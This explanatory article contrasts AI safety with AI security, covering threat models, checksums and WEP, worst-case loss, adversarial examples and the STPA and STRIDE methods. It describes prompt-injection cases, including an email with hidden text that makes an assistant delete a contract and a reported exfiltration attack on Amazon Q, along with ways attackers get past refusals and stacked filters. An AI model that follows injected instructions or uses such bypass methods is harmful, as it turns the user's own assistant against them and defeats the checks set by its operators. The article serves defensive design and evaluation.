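# Evaluating AI safety measures against accidents and against attackers

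## What is the difference between an accidental failure and an attack?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm by accident, while everyone uses it in good faith, or because someone deliberately makes it fail. Developers guard against both in much the same ways, by training models to decline dangerous requests, filtering inputs and outputs, limiting what a system can access, and monitoring what it does. A measure that prevents most accidents may still do little against a determined attacker, so a single verdict on whether it "works" can mislead.

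An AI assistant with access to someone's email and documents might delete a signed contract by accident or because of an attack. In the accident, the user asks it to clear out old drafts of the contract, and it also deletes the signed copy, which is in the same folder under a careless file name. In the attack, the user asks for a summary of the morning's email. One message contains a line in white type on a white background telling any AI that reads it to delete the contract, and the assistant does so. The user loses the same file either way. Nobody intended the accident, which will recur about as often as people give files careless names, whereas the attacker wants the file deleted and can reword the line and send it again if the trick fails.

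### The basic terms

Deleting the contract through a misunderstanding is an accidental failure, meaning harm that occurs when nobody is trying to make the system fail. The sender of the doctored email is an attacker, or adversary, someone who deliberately looks for inputs or actions that make the system fail.

A threat model is a statement of what could go wrong, who or what would cause it, and by what means. It need not involve an attacker. "Users give vague instructions, and the assistant can delete files without asking" is a threat model for an accident, and "strangers can send the user email, and the assistant reads all of it" is one for an attack. The definition of threat modelling in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers both, since it includes anticipating how a system could be misused "or otherwise cause harm".

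A safety measure is anything that developers or operators add to a system to prevent or limit harm, such as training, filters, access rules or monitoring. Other writers say "safeguard" or "guardrail". The term covers measures against both accidents and attackers.

Two common attacks on language models differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the system reads, such as an email or a web page. These instructions redirect the system against the wishes of the user, who is usually the victim. The white line of text is a prompt injection. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that injected text could make Amazon's business assistant, Q, produce malicious links during a chat. If a user clicked one, the chat history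 was sent to the attacker's server.

### Safety and security before AI

Engineers in older industries distinguish between safety, which broadly means protection from unintended harm, and security, which broadly means protection from deliberate harm. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) use aviation as an example in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, a position paper led from Princeton University. Aviation safety involves standards for aircraft and procedures for operating them, while security involves screening passengers and cargo, reinforcing cockpit doors and putting police on flights. The two jobs need different experts and resources.

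The nuclear industry also distinguishes accidents from attacks. Nuclear safety is about accidents, while nuclear security, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's factsheet *Nuclear Safety and Security* (2019), is about theft, sabotage, unauthorised access and other malicious acts. Both exist to protect people, property and the environment from radiation. The distinction also mattered in diplomacy. Qi and colleagues recount that the United States often found it easier to share safety techniques with other countries than security techniques, because explaining how it guarded its own facilities could expose their weak points. Negotiators therefore had to specify which of the two they meant, which took care because Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for both.

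Engineers are still bothered that the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (in English, *Not All anquan Is the Same*), proposes a separate Chinese word for security and borrows a rule of thumb from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby: safety concerns harm that a system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. Zhao grants that this is not a complete definition. It also doesn't quite match the division between accident and malice, because a burglar and a lightning strike both come from the environment.

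Older industries also disagree about how to use the words "safety" and "security". *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared their use in power grids, nuclear generation and telecommunications, and found inconsistencies and overlaps. The field of AI therefore has no ready-made vocabulary to borrow from these industries.

### Why "AI safety" often means both

The AI field's vocabulary developed differently. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the broad sense of "AI safety" to worries, prominent from the mid-2000s, about hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence. Safety meant protecting humanity from such machines, and human attackers were not the main concern. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and co-authors, turned to existing machine learning and concentrated on accidents, treating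 security as a closely related field. As more people used AI and more kinds of harm became apparent, some researchers broadened "safety" to include attacks, while others treated safety as a part of security.

Governments mostly used "AI safety" in the broad sense. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines it as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which "could be deliberate or accidental". It defines AI security more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attacks by malicious actors. Bengio and colleagues similarly use safety to cover "malicious misuse or system malfunctions" and security to cover technical interference such as cyberattacks. Under these definitions, a fraudster who gets a chatbot to write scam letters is a safety problem and a thief who copies the chatbot's source code is a security problem, though both act deliberately.

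The US National Science Foundation treated safety as separate from security in its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* funding programme, which expressly excluded research on securing such systems against adversaries.

The name of the UK's AI Security Institute is a poor guide to which kind of failure it studies. The government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (14 February 2025) announced that the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute, with a new team on criminal misuse and no focus on bias or freedom of speech. In the same release Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later a ministerial statement gave the institute a critical role in dealing with risks from the models themselves as well as from malicious users (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

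Qi and colleagues worry about policy written by people who define "safety" differently. Academics might campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming that these include attacks, while officials who use the term more narrowly draft rules about accidents only, and nobody notices the gap. Something similar happened with medical devices. American manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, yet in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance to make sure that they considered cybersecurity. For AI, Qi and colleagues point out that a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models contains "safety" 299 times and "security" five times. This is weak evidence, since a developer can discuss attacks without using the word "security". Their complaint that such reports seldom treated adversarial weaknesses systematically is more convincing.

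### Two ways to draw the line

Qi and colleagues separate two questions that older terminology conflates, namely what needs protecting and whether the threat model includes an adversary. Safety objectives protect the outside world from the system, and security objectives protect the system itself, including its training data and guardrails. Safety work has traditionally assumed no adversary and security work has assumed one, but only by convention. An attacker who takes control of a system can use it to hurt people, so even someone who only wants to protect the outside world has to consider attackers.

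Separating harm to the outside world from failures within the system helps clarify a dispute about jailbreaks. Critics say that when a jailbroken model explains how to build a bomb, the instructions are naive and impractical, so the jailbreak does not matter. They have a point if the only concern is harm to the outside world. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail is a part of the system that should hold, so breaking it is a security failure even if nobody gets hurt. Studying these failures now helps prepare for models whose answers would be dangerous.

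Lin and colleagues distinguish accidental failures from attacks by whether anyone intended the harm. They call an AI system safe if it avoids "unintended harmful outcomes" despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. They call it secure if it is resilient against "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", so that its secrets are protected, its workings are unaltered and it remains available.

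A message that Alice sends to Bob illustrates the difference. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the message. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum is no use against Eve, who alters the message on purpose, because she can calculate a new one for the altered version. Against Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold, even though the damage to the message might be the same as noise would cause.

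Neither paper works through the four events below. The entries follow from their definitions.

| Event | What suffers, on the scheme of Qi and colleagues | Threat model, on the same scheme | Class, on the scheme of Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misreads a request and deletes the contract | The outside world | No adversary | Safety |
| A hidden instruction makes the assistant delete the contract | The system's integrity, then the outside world | Adversary | Security, leading to a safety failure |
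| A rival extracts private training data from a model | The system itself | Adversary | Security |
| Someone asks a chatbot outright for help with a fraud and gets it | The outside world | Adversary, though one making no effort | Unclear |

The fraud is harder to classify. It falls outside Lin and colleagues' definition of safety because the harm was intended, but it fits badly under their definition of security because the fraudster attacked nothing and only made a request. They assign deliberate misuse to security, though they acknowledge that it is hard to classify, and they list under safety the measures that should have stopped the request, which are training on human feedback and content moderation filters. Their single question is easier to apply, and it is probably good enough for deciding whether a problem should go to a safety engineer or a security engineer. The scheme with two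 questions is better for judging a safety measure, because it lets an evaluator consider one measure with one purpose under two different threat models.

### Judging each measure twice

Qi and colleagues' proposal concerns the difference between accidental failures and attacks. By 2024 developers routinely trained language models to follow human preferences and decline harmful requests, and many added filters that screened inputs and outputs. Security researchers then showed that jailbreaks bypassed the training and specially crafted inputs bypassed the filters. Some observers concluded that the measures were worthless.

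Qi and colleagues think this conclusion conflates two findings. They argue that the measures do reduce accidental harm, which counts in their favour even though they are not robust against attackers. They propose evaluating performance "with respect to non-adversarial and adversarial threat models separately" and stating the scope of each assessment, so that people know what to expect from a measure. They cite a precedent in image recognition, where a defence that attackers had already beaten still helped with ordinary image corruption.

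For the assistant with the contract, the developer would therefore report two results where it might have reported one. Suppose the developer trains the assistant to check a file's contents before deleting it. One test would count the wrong deletions that remain when ordinary users give sloppy instructions. Another would have people plant hidden instructions to try to get files deleted. A good result on the first test remains valid even if every planted instruction succeeds, but it doesn't justify letting the assistant read email from strangers unsupervised.

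Watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify text or images as AI-made, show what goes wrong when people skip this step. A watermark informs the public adequately if nobody tries to remove it. But someone who wants to pass off AI-made text as human can often remove the mark, for instance by rewording the text. Qi and colleagues say that policymakers write labelling laws suited to honest users, then expect those laws to stop deliberate deception as well.

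The paper argues for its proposal but does not test it experimentally. It cites earlier studies to support the claim that training and filters reduce accidental harm, but gives no figure for how much harm they prevent. The argument for judging measures separately against accidents and against attackers does not depend on that figure, though the argument for keeping any particular measure does.

Qi and colleagues do not claim that protection against accidents is enough. They argue that to prevent malicious use, developers also have to defend the guardrail itself, because a determined adversary will not send a plain harmful request and "naively wait for rejection". Where a failure would be catastrophic, they want security strong enough to keep the harm within bounds even in the worst case. Lin and colleagues agree that neither kind of protection makes up for a lack of the other, and compare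 a sound building that burglars can enter with a fortified one that has faulty wiring.

Qi and colleagues warn that an organisation that cares only about strong attackers may reject a cheap measure because a determined person could get round it, and so lose its protection against everyday mistakes. They also admit that the two threat models can be hard to tell apart, as when people give a chatbot provocative inputs out of curiosity or for fun.

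## Why can a safety measure stop accidents but not attackers?

The checksum on Alice's message to Bob catches nearly all accidental damage, but it can't catch a deliberate change by someone who also recalculates the checksum. One common type is the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which treats a message as a long binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carrying, and keeps the remainder. A 32-bit CRC has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so a message thoroughly scrambled by noise has about one chance in 4.3 billion of matching its checksum. A link that scrambled one message every second would let a bad one through about once in 136 years.

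In a report on checksums for aircraft systems, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the same odds for scrambled data and adds that a well-chosen CRC does better when noise flips only a few bits. Some CRCs catch every corruption of up to three bits. But the FAA assumes in its analysis that errors affect bits randomly and independently. Even some accidents break that assumption. For example, a hardware fault can corrupt bits in a regular pattern.

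An attacker, Eve, can defeat a 32-bit checksum every time by altering the message and recalculating the checksum to match. The 1-in-4.3-billion chance that the checksum misses an accidental error doesn't affect how hard this is. A 64-bit checksum would make accidental misses another 4.3 billion times rarer, but Eve would need almost no extra effort to recalculate it.

### How Wi-Fi came to rely on a checksum

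The first Wi-Fi security protocol, Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP), used a 32-bit checksum (CRC) to stop people tampering with messages in transit, and encrypted the checksum together with the message. *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, 2001) showed that an attacker could still alter an encrypted message without reading it and without the recipient noticing. The encryption had seemed to prevent this, because computing a checksum for the altered message seemed to require reading the original.

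The attack exploits the linearity of CRCs. When someone flips bits in a message, the positions of those bits alone determine which checksum bits flip. WEP's cipher, RC4, has a similar property. It generates a secret stream of random-looking bits and flips each message bit wherever the stream has a 1, an operation called exclusive or (XOR). If Eve flips a bit of the encrypted message, the same bit flips in Bob's decrypted message.

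In a toy version, Alice XORs the two halves of an eight-bit message to get a four-bit checksum. Her message is 1011 0110, so the checksum is 1101. Eve can see neither, but she wants to flip the first bit of the message. She knows that flipping the first bit of any message flips the first bit of its checksum, so she flips both in the encrypted version. Bob decrypts it and gets the message 0011 0110 and the checksum 0101. He XORs the two halves of the message, gets 0101, and accepts the message.

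Linearity means that c(M ⊕ D) = c(M) ⊕ c(D), where M is the message, c(M) is its checksum, D is the pattern of bits that Eve wants to flip and ⊕ is XOR. Eve can compute c(D) without knowing M. A set of slides about the attack, *Message Modification*, gives the example of changing the dollar amount in a funds transfer when part of the message is unknown.

A non-linear checksum would have prevented this trick, but attackers could still have forged WEP messages. Borisov and colleagues describe a second attack that works against any checksum computed without a key. Eve emails Bob and captures the encrypted message when he reads it over Wi-Fi. She XORs the original message with its encrypted form to get the secret stream. WEP let senders reuse an old stream indefinitely, so she can then encrypt anything she likes, with a correct checksum.

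Borisov and colleagues concluded that only a keyed message authentication code would be strong enough. Without the key, Eve can only guess the code, so her changes are no more likely to go undetected than random noise. With a well-designed 32-bit code, a guess succeeds about once in 4.3 billion tries.

### Average harm and worst harm

In his foreword to Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2001), Bruce Schneier says reliable software has to withstand the random faults of "Murphy's computer". Secure software has to work on "Satan's computer", where an intelligent adversary tries to make things fail in the worst way at the worst time. Mathematically, reliability depends on the average harm from random faults, while security depends on the maximum harm an adversary can cause.

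Let L(x) be the harm that results from an input x, and P(x) the probability that x turns up in ordinary use. Limiting accidents means improving average-case performance by reducing the expected loss, which is the sum of P(x) × L(x) over all inputs. Limiting attacks means improving worst-case performance by reducing the maximum loss, which is the largest L(x) among the inputs an attacker can reach and doesn't depend on P(x). A measure that prevents harm from 999 of 1,000 equally common and equally harmful inputs cuts the expected loss by 99.9% but doesn't reduce the maximum loss.

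Suppose a certain odd phrase makes the file assistant delete the wrong file, and the phrase appears in one in a million ordinary requests. The developer should expect about ten wrong deletions in ten million requests. If an earlier version failed once in a thousand requests, it would have made about 10,000 wrong deletions, so the developer has made a real improvement. But as Qi and colleagues point out, an attacker who controls what triggers a one-in-a-million failure may be able to exploit it 100% of the time. Someone who knows the phrase and sends it ten million times gets ten million wrong deletions. The improvement doesn't protect against that person, though it may have made the phrase harder to find.

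How much harder it is to stop attackers than accidents depends on how the attackers look for a failure. An attacker who only sends ordinary requests is as likely to cause a failure on each try as an ordinary user is. If the measure fails with probability p on each try, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for p = one in a million.

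| Number of requests | Expected failures in ordinary use | Chance of at least one failure | Failures if the attacker knows the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 10,000,000 |

Operators can make repeated blind guessing impractical by limiting the number of tries. TKIP, the stopgap replacement for WEP on existing Wi-Fi hardware, had a keyed code so weak that an attacker could expect to forge a message in roughly half a million attempts. But after a forged message failed the check, the devices had to change keys, which they could do only once a minute. At that rate, half a million guesses take about a year.

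Limits on tries do much less against a directed search, in which the attacker learns from each failure. For example, a fault might appear only when 20 yes-or-no features of the input all have the right values. These features have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations, so a blind search takes about half a million tries on average. If the system's response shows whether each change helped, the attacker can settle the features one by one in about 20 tries.

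Borisov and colleagues found a search of this kind in WEP. Eve intercepts an encrypted packet, flips two chosen bits, corrects the checksum and sends the packet on. If the recipient's computer acknowledges the packet, she learns that the two original bits were different, and if it doesn't, that they were the same. Each attempt gives her one bit of information, and by repeating it with other pairs she can recover almost the whole message. Chatbots can leak information in a similar way, since a user can tell from a half-hearted refusal that the last rewording helped. The first person to find a working phrase can also publish it, so others don't have to repeat the search.

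Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests by minimising its average loss. Qi and colleagues describe how developers collect a large set of forbidden requests and adjust the model until it is less likely to answer them. The model should then also be less likely to answer similar requests, but an attacker has every reason to write one unlike those in the set. The alternative is a minimax approach, which minimises the maximum loss. In adversarial training, for instance, developers repeatedly search for inputs that the current model handles badly and train on those. Nobody can try every input, so the protection is limited by how well the search finds the model's failures.

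### Why estimating the odds of an attack is not enough

To keep using averages, a defender would have to estimate how likely each attack is. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that these estimates differ from those for natural hazards, because an attacker may read the defender's forecast and pick a target the defender thought unlikely, whereas an earthquake does not depend on anyone's forecast. Some analysts of terrorism have proposed making such estimates because they see no difference in principle between the two kinds.

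Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can afford to cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000 each. If the attacker has to choose on those odds alone, plan B is the obvious choice. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for splitting the budget.

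Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether plan B would work, and switches to plan A if it wouldn't. Defending only against B still saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the budget saves 576,000. The best choice has changed even though the defender's estimates for the two plans have stayed the same. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders who cannot tell what attackers may learn should consider every set of attack probabilities that fits the facts and choose the defence with the smallest maximum expected loss.

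Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of a defender who has a limited budget and many sites to protect. Against chance events, the defender should concentrate on the priority sites where spending has the highest impact. Against an adversary, the defender should spread the money to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. A budget allocated for either threat therefore buys less protection against the other than it could.

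### Random and worst-case disturbances

The gap between an average and a maximum can be very large even when an attacker is limited to tiny changes. The simplest case is a linear classifier. This program sorts images by multiplying each pixel's brightness by a fixed weight, adding the results and checking whether the total is above a threshold.

Suppose a model multiplies the brightness of each pixel in a 10,000-pixel image by a weight of either +1 or −1, then adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten the pixels with positive weights by 0.01 and darken the others by 0.01. Every change then pushes the total in the same direction, so it moves by 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. Random noise of the same size brightens some pixels and darkens others regardless of their weights, so most of the changes cancel out and the total typically moves by about √10,000 × 0.01 = 1. Similarly,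 in 10,000 coin tosses, the numbers of heads and tails usually differ by something like 100 and practically never by thousands.

If the image's score is 50 above the threshold, noise of this size has essentially no chance of changing the classification, but the attacker can change it with half the permitted disturbance. In general, for an input of d numbers, a random disturbance moves the score about 1/√d as far as the worst disturbance of the same size, so the gap is wider for inputs with more numbers.

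*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) showed that, for a linear classifier, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest disturbance an attacker could choose to cause a mistake, where d is the number of values in the input. Neural networks are not linear, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that the same relationship holds for them as long as the boundary between classes is nearly flat close to the image. For the ImageNet photographs used in that paper, √d is about 400, so noise has to be roughly 400 times as large as the attacker's disturbance. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, such as the rounding of pixel values.

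The 2016 paper also considers attackers who can choose the worst disturbance only from a small, randomly selected set of directions. If the attacker controls m directions out of d, the disturbance has to be about √(d/m) times as large as the unrestricted worst case. An attacker with 1% of the directions therefore needs a disturbance only ten times as large. Tests on four neural networks came within about 10% of this prediction on average. In one demonstration, the researchers hid faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in a photograph, and the network classified it as a pineapple. A defender therefore can't assume that a mostly random disturbance is harmless.

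A classifier that does well in noise may therefore still misclassify images very close to the original. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) calculate how close for small colour images made up of 3,072 numbers. They measure the distance between two images by squaring the difference in each number, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The noise they add typically moves an image a distance of 5.54. If a linear classifier gets 1% of the noisy images wrong, there must be a misclassified image only 0.23 from the original, more than 20 times closer. The neural networks they tested came close to the same relationship between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error.

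A better design could not avoid this without also lowering the error rate. Ford and colleagues use a geometric theorem to show that, for any classifier with a 1% error rate in this noise, at least half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. A linear boundary is the best possible case. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves a similar result for artificial data points on spheres, where the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error for any model.

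These figures should not be applied to chatbots. They concern small changes to an image's pixels, whereas someone attacking a chatbot works with text and can rewrite the whole message. The cancelling effect probably carries over roughly. A typical user's typos and odd phrasings have no common purpose, so some make a content filter more likely to flag the message and others make it less likely. An attacker can keep only the changes that make flagging less likely.

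### Why adding layers helps less against attackers

Developers often use several measures together, such as one filter on what goes into a model and another on what comes out. Suppose each filter misses 1% of accidental harmful exchanges, and the misses are independent, meaning an exchange that gets past the first filter is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Of 10,000 such exchanges, the first filter misses 100 and the second catches 99 of those, so together they miss one, or 0.01%.

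The two filters may not be independent. If the developer trained both on the same examples, they may well have the same blind spots. A second filter that missed half of what the first one missed would let through 50 of the 10,000 exchanges, 50 times as many as if the filters were independent. Shared blind spots matter for accidents too, and developers can measure them by checking how often both filters miss the same exchange.

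Two filters give limited protection against an attacker even if their misses are truly independent. Independence describes how the misses are distributed across ordinary traffic, and one exchange in 10,000 still gets past both filters. If the system behaves the same way each time, an attacker who finds that exchange can repeat it and succeed every time. The filters stop the attacker completely only if no harmful exchange can pass both.

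For someone trying harmful requests at random, adding a second filter raises the average number of attempts needed to get through from about 100 to 10,000. But an attacker who can tell which filter blocked an attempt may be able to get past them one at a time, perhaps by using harmless-looking wording for the first and then also asking for the answer in code for the second. The numbers of attempts then add instead of multiplying, so about 200 are enough. Developers can make this harder by giving the same response whichever filter blocks a request.

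The slides *Message Authentication in WEP* point out that a lower layer of the Wi-Fi protocol already had a CRC, a checksum that detects noise. WEP's own CRC therefore added little protection against accidents, and it added none against an attacker, who could make both checksums valid.

The weak checksum also undermined the encryption, even though encryption was a different kind of layer. Borisov and colleagues describe how Eve can intercept an encrypted packet she can't read, change its destination to an internet address she controls, and send it to the Wi-Fi access point. The access point decrypts the packet, as it would any other, and forwards it to her, so she can read the message without breaking the cipher.

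### When protection against accidents also stops attackers

A measure that protects against accidents also protects against attackers when its protection does not depend on which inputs are likely. For example, a cyclic redundancy check (CRC) that catches every corruption of up to three bits does so whether noise or an attacker flipped them. But an attacker can flip as many bits as she likes, so she would choose a corruption that the guarantee doesn't cover.

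Reducing the error rate can also help, but the reduction has to be very large. In Ford and colleagues' example, a 1% error rate in noise means that half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error. Doubling that distance requires an error rate of no more than about one in 600,000, and even then errors are much closer than the distance noise typically moves an image. Smaller reductions still bring some benefit. When Ford and colleagues trained networks on noisy images, the nearest errors also moved further from the original images on average, though training on worst-case disturbances moved them further still.

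Measures that limit the damage after a failure often work against both accidents and attacks. With a backup, the user can recover a signed contract whether a vague request or a hidden instruction caused the deletion. Emergency planners in the United States use the term "all-hazards" for protection meant to work against every type of emergency, including natural disasters and terrorism. Zhuang and Bier (2007) object that this approach tends to concentrate on emergency response more than prevention, and that it does not explicitly consider how terrorists will analyse and respond to the defences. The backup has this second weakness too, because a careless request is unlikely to destroy both copies, but an attacker who knows about the backup will try to delete it as well. It therefore has to be stored somewhere the assistant can't reach.

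The most dependable option is to remove the dangerous ability altogether. An assistant that has no means of deleting files can't delete the contract, no matter how vague the request or how clever the hidden instruction. This reduces both the expected loss and the maximum loss from deletion to zero, but users have to delete their own files. The developer also has to remove every other way of causing the same harm. An assistant that can't delete the contract but can replace its text with a blank page is nearly as dangerous as before.

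Borisov and colleagues gave similar advice to organisations that used WEP. They recommended putting the wireless network outside the organisation's firewall, treating it as no more trustworthy than the internet, and removing any direct route from it to the internet. Without that route, an access point can't forward Eve's decrypted packets to her. But she can still work out a message bit by bit from the acknowledgements, because she only needs to be within radio range to do so. Borisov and colleagues therefore also recommended that users connect through a virtual private network, which protects the traffic separately, so the organisation no longer had to rely on WEP.

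## How is a threat model written for each case?

An AI office assistant reads its user's email and can send messages on the user's behalf. It could leak a confidential contract by sending it to the wrong Chris in the address book, or by following an instruction that a competitor hid in an email. The developer needs to foresee both, which takes different methods. Safety engineers look for accidents with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. Security engineers look for attacks with threat modelling, and many of them use the term "threat model" only for attackers.

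### Finding accidents

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of the system's parts. For each part, engineers write down how it could fail, what would follow and how serious that would be. They then rank the failures by priority in a table. In the office assistant's table, one row might cover the address book going offline, so that the assistant can't look anyone up.

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction: engineers start from an event they want to prevent and work back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They draw these as a diagram and can often calculate the event's probability. Suppose an assistant leaks a confidential file by choosing the wrong recipient in three messages out of 100,000, and by attaching the wrong file in two out of 100,000. Either mistake is enough to cause a leak, so engineers add the rates and get about five in 100,000.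 If the user checks every message and misses one leak in ten, a leak requires both a mistake and a missed check, so engineers multiply the two rates and get about five in a million.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that these methods suit hardware and not AI. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of its design and can only be fixed by changing that design. FMEA also examines one part at a time, so it misses failures caused by interactions between parts. When the assistant emails the wrong Chris, no part has broken. The address book correctly lists two people called Chris, the model picks one, and the mail program delivers the message as instructed.

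Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding failures of this kind. It grew out of an accident model by the engineer Nancy Leveson. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a paper about AI tools for safety analysis, Leveson's insight was that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, and not with a broken part. Engineers already use STPA in aviation, rail and the car industry. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to an AI company whose research agent has access to confidential code. The analysis has four stages:

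1. List the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Each hazard can be turned round to give a constraint. "The assistant sends confidential files to outsiders" becomes "the assistant must not send confidential files to outsiders".
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back. The controllers can be people, teams or programs.
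3. For each command, look for unsafe control actions. There are four possibilities to check: the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it causes harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen, and write requirements to prevent them.

The office assistant's main command is "send a message". Stages three and four might produce this table:

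| How the command could be unsafe | Accident | Cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't send a message | It never confirms a delivery, and the supplier cancels | It mistakes a saved draft for a sent message | Check the mail server's records before reporting a message as sent |
| It sends a harmful message | The contract goes to the wrong Chris | Two contacts share a first name | Ask the user whenever a name matches more than one contact |
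| It sends at the wrong time | It accepts an order that the customer cancelled an hour ago | It answers the oldest email first | Read the whole thread before replying |
| It carries on for too long | It still forwards mail to a colleague after the user's holiday | Nobody set an end date | Require an end date for all forwarding |

Loss scenarios can involve the organisation as well as the software. In one of Mylius's scenarios, a team detects a leak but delays shutting the agent down because of commercial pressure to finish urgent research. In another, a command to erase the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nobody has provided a way to check that the memory is gone. An FMEA might well find the bug but would probably miss the commercial pressure, because the shutdown mechanism itself works.

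There is still little evidence that STPA prevents accidents in AI systems. Mylius worked through one scenario and doesn't claim that other systematic methods would have missed the same causes. Mylius also took the list of hazards from an existing threat model, so the analysis could only be as complete as that list. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA for AI, applied it to three real cases and tested the resulting guidelines with graduate students, which mainly shows that people can use it. Mylius also cites a more encouraging pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in existing services. They judged that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but they made that judgement in hindsight and it concerned service reliability.

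### Finding attacks

Microsoft's STRIDE method starts from a diagram of how data moves through a system. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes four steps: drawing the diagram, listing threats, choosing countermeasures and verifying the result. The diagram shows processes, data stores, outside parties and the data flows between them. It also marks trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of the system that deserve different levels of trust. In the office assistant's diagram, a stranger's email crosses a trust boundary on its way to the model, which can then use the "send" command.

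Microsoft wanted engineers with only a little security expertise to be able to find the important threats, so STRIDE gives them a checklist. As Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* explains, they go through every element of the diagram and ask whether any of six kinds of threat applies. Each kind violates a property that the system should have. Tampering violates integrity, for example, and information disclosure violates confidentiality. The result is a list of threats and countermeasures:

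| Kind of threat | Attack on the office assistant | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (a false identity) | A stranger poses as the finance director and asks for the payroll file | Send company files only to addresses in the staff directory |
| Tampering (unauthorised changes) | A hidden instruction changes the bank details on an outgoing invoice | Take bank details only from the accounts system |
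| Repudiation (denying an action) | An employee has the assistant send a damaging message, then denies it | Keep a log of requests that neither employees nor the assistant can edit |
| Information disclosure | A hidden instruction sends the contract to a competitor | Never let text from outsiders determine recipients or attachments |
| Denial of service (overloading) | Someone sends thousands of long emails to use up the assistant's quota | Limit how much of the quota one sender can use, and the total for unknown senders |
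| Elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorised powers) | A stranger's email makes the assistant set up permanent forwarding | Let only the user change settings, through a separate screen |

Mistakenly choosing the wrong Chris and the competitor's attack cause the same loss but lead to different requirements. Asking the user whenever a name matches two contacts won't stop the competitor, whose hidden instruction will contain a full, unambiguous address. The mistake can still happen if outsiders' text is prevented from determining recipients, because the request came from the user. Requiring an end date for forwarding also won't stop an attacker, who will choose one ten years away.

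AI developers have had to broaden STRIDE's categories. In *STRIDE-AI* (2026), tampering includes contaminating a model's training data, and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) argues that STRIDE still captures the reasoning and emergent behaviour of AI agents poorly. This is a fair criticism of the diagram, where the whole model may be a single box. The diagram shows that a stranger's email can reach the model, but not which emails will change what the model does.

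In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) argued that "security" means little unless people also know the answers to "Secure from whom?" and "Secure for how long?". An attack tree covers one attacker's goal, which the analyst puts at the root, with the ways of reaching it on the branches. Analysts can then estimate an attack's cost, impact or likelihood, using methods that *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) surveys.

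An attack tree looks like a fault tree, but the arithmetic can be very different. Suppose the competitor could steal the user's password with 40 hours of work. Hiding an instruction in an email takes 11 hours, one to find the user's address and ten to find wording that works. A competitor who wants the quickest attack will hide the instruction. If better training makes the wording take 100 hours to find, the competitor will steal the password instead, so the time needed to get the contract rises only to 40 hours. Further training against hidden instructions won't raise it any more, whereas in the fault tree every reduction in wrong recipients reduces the number of leaks.

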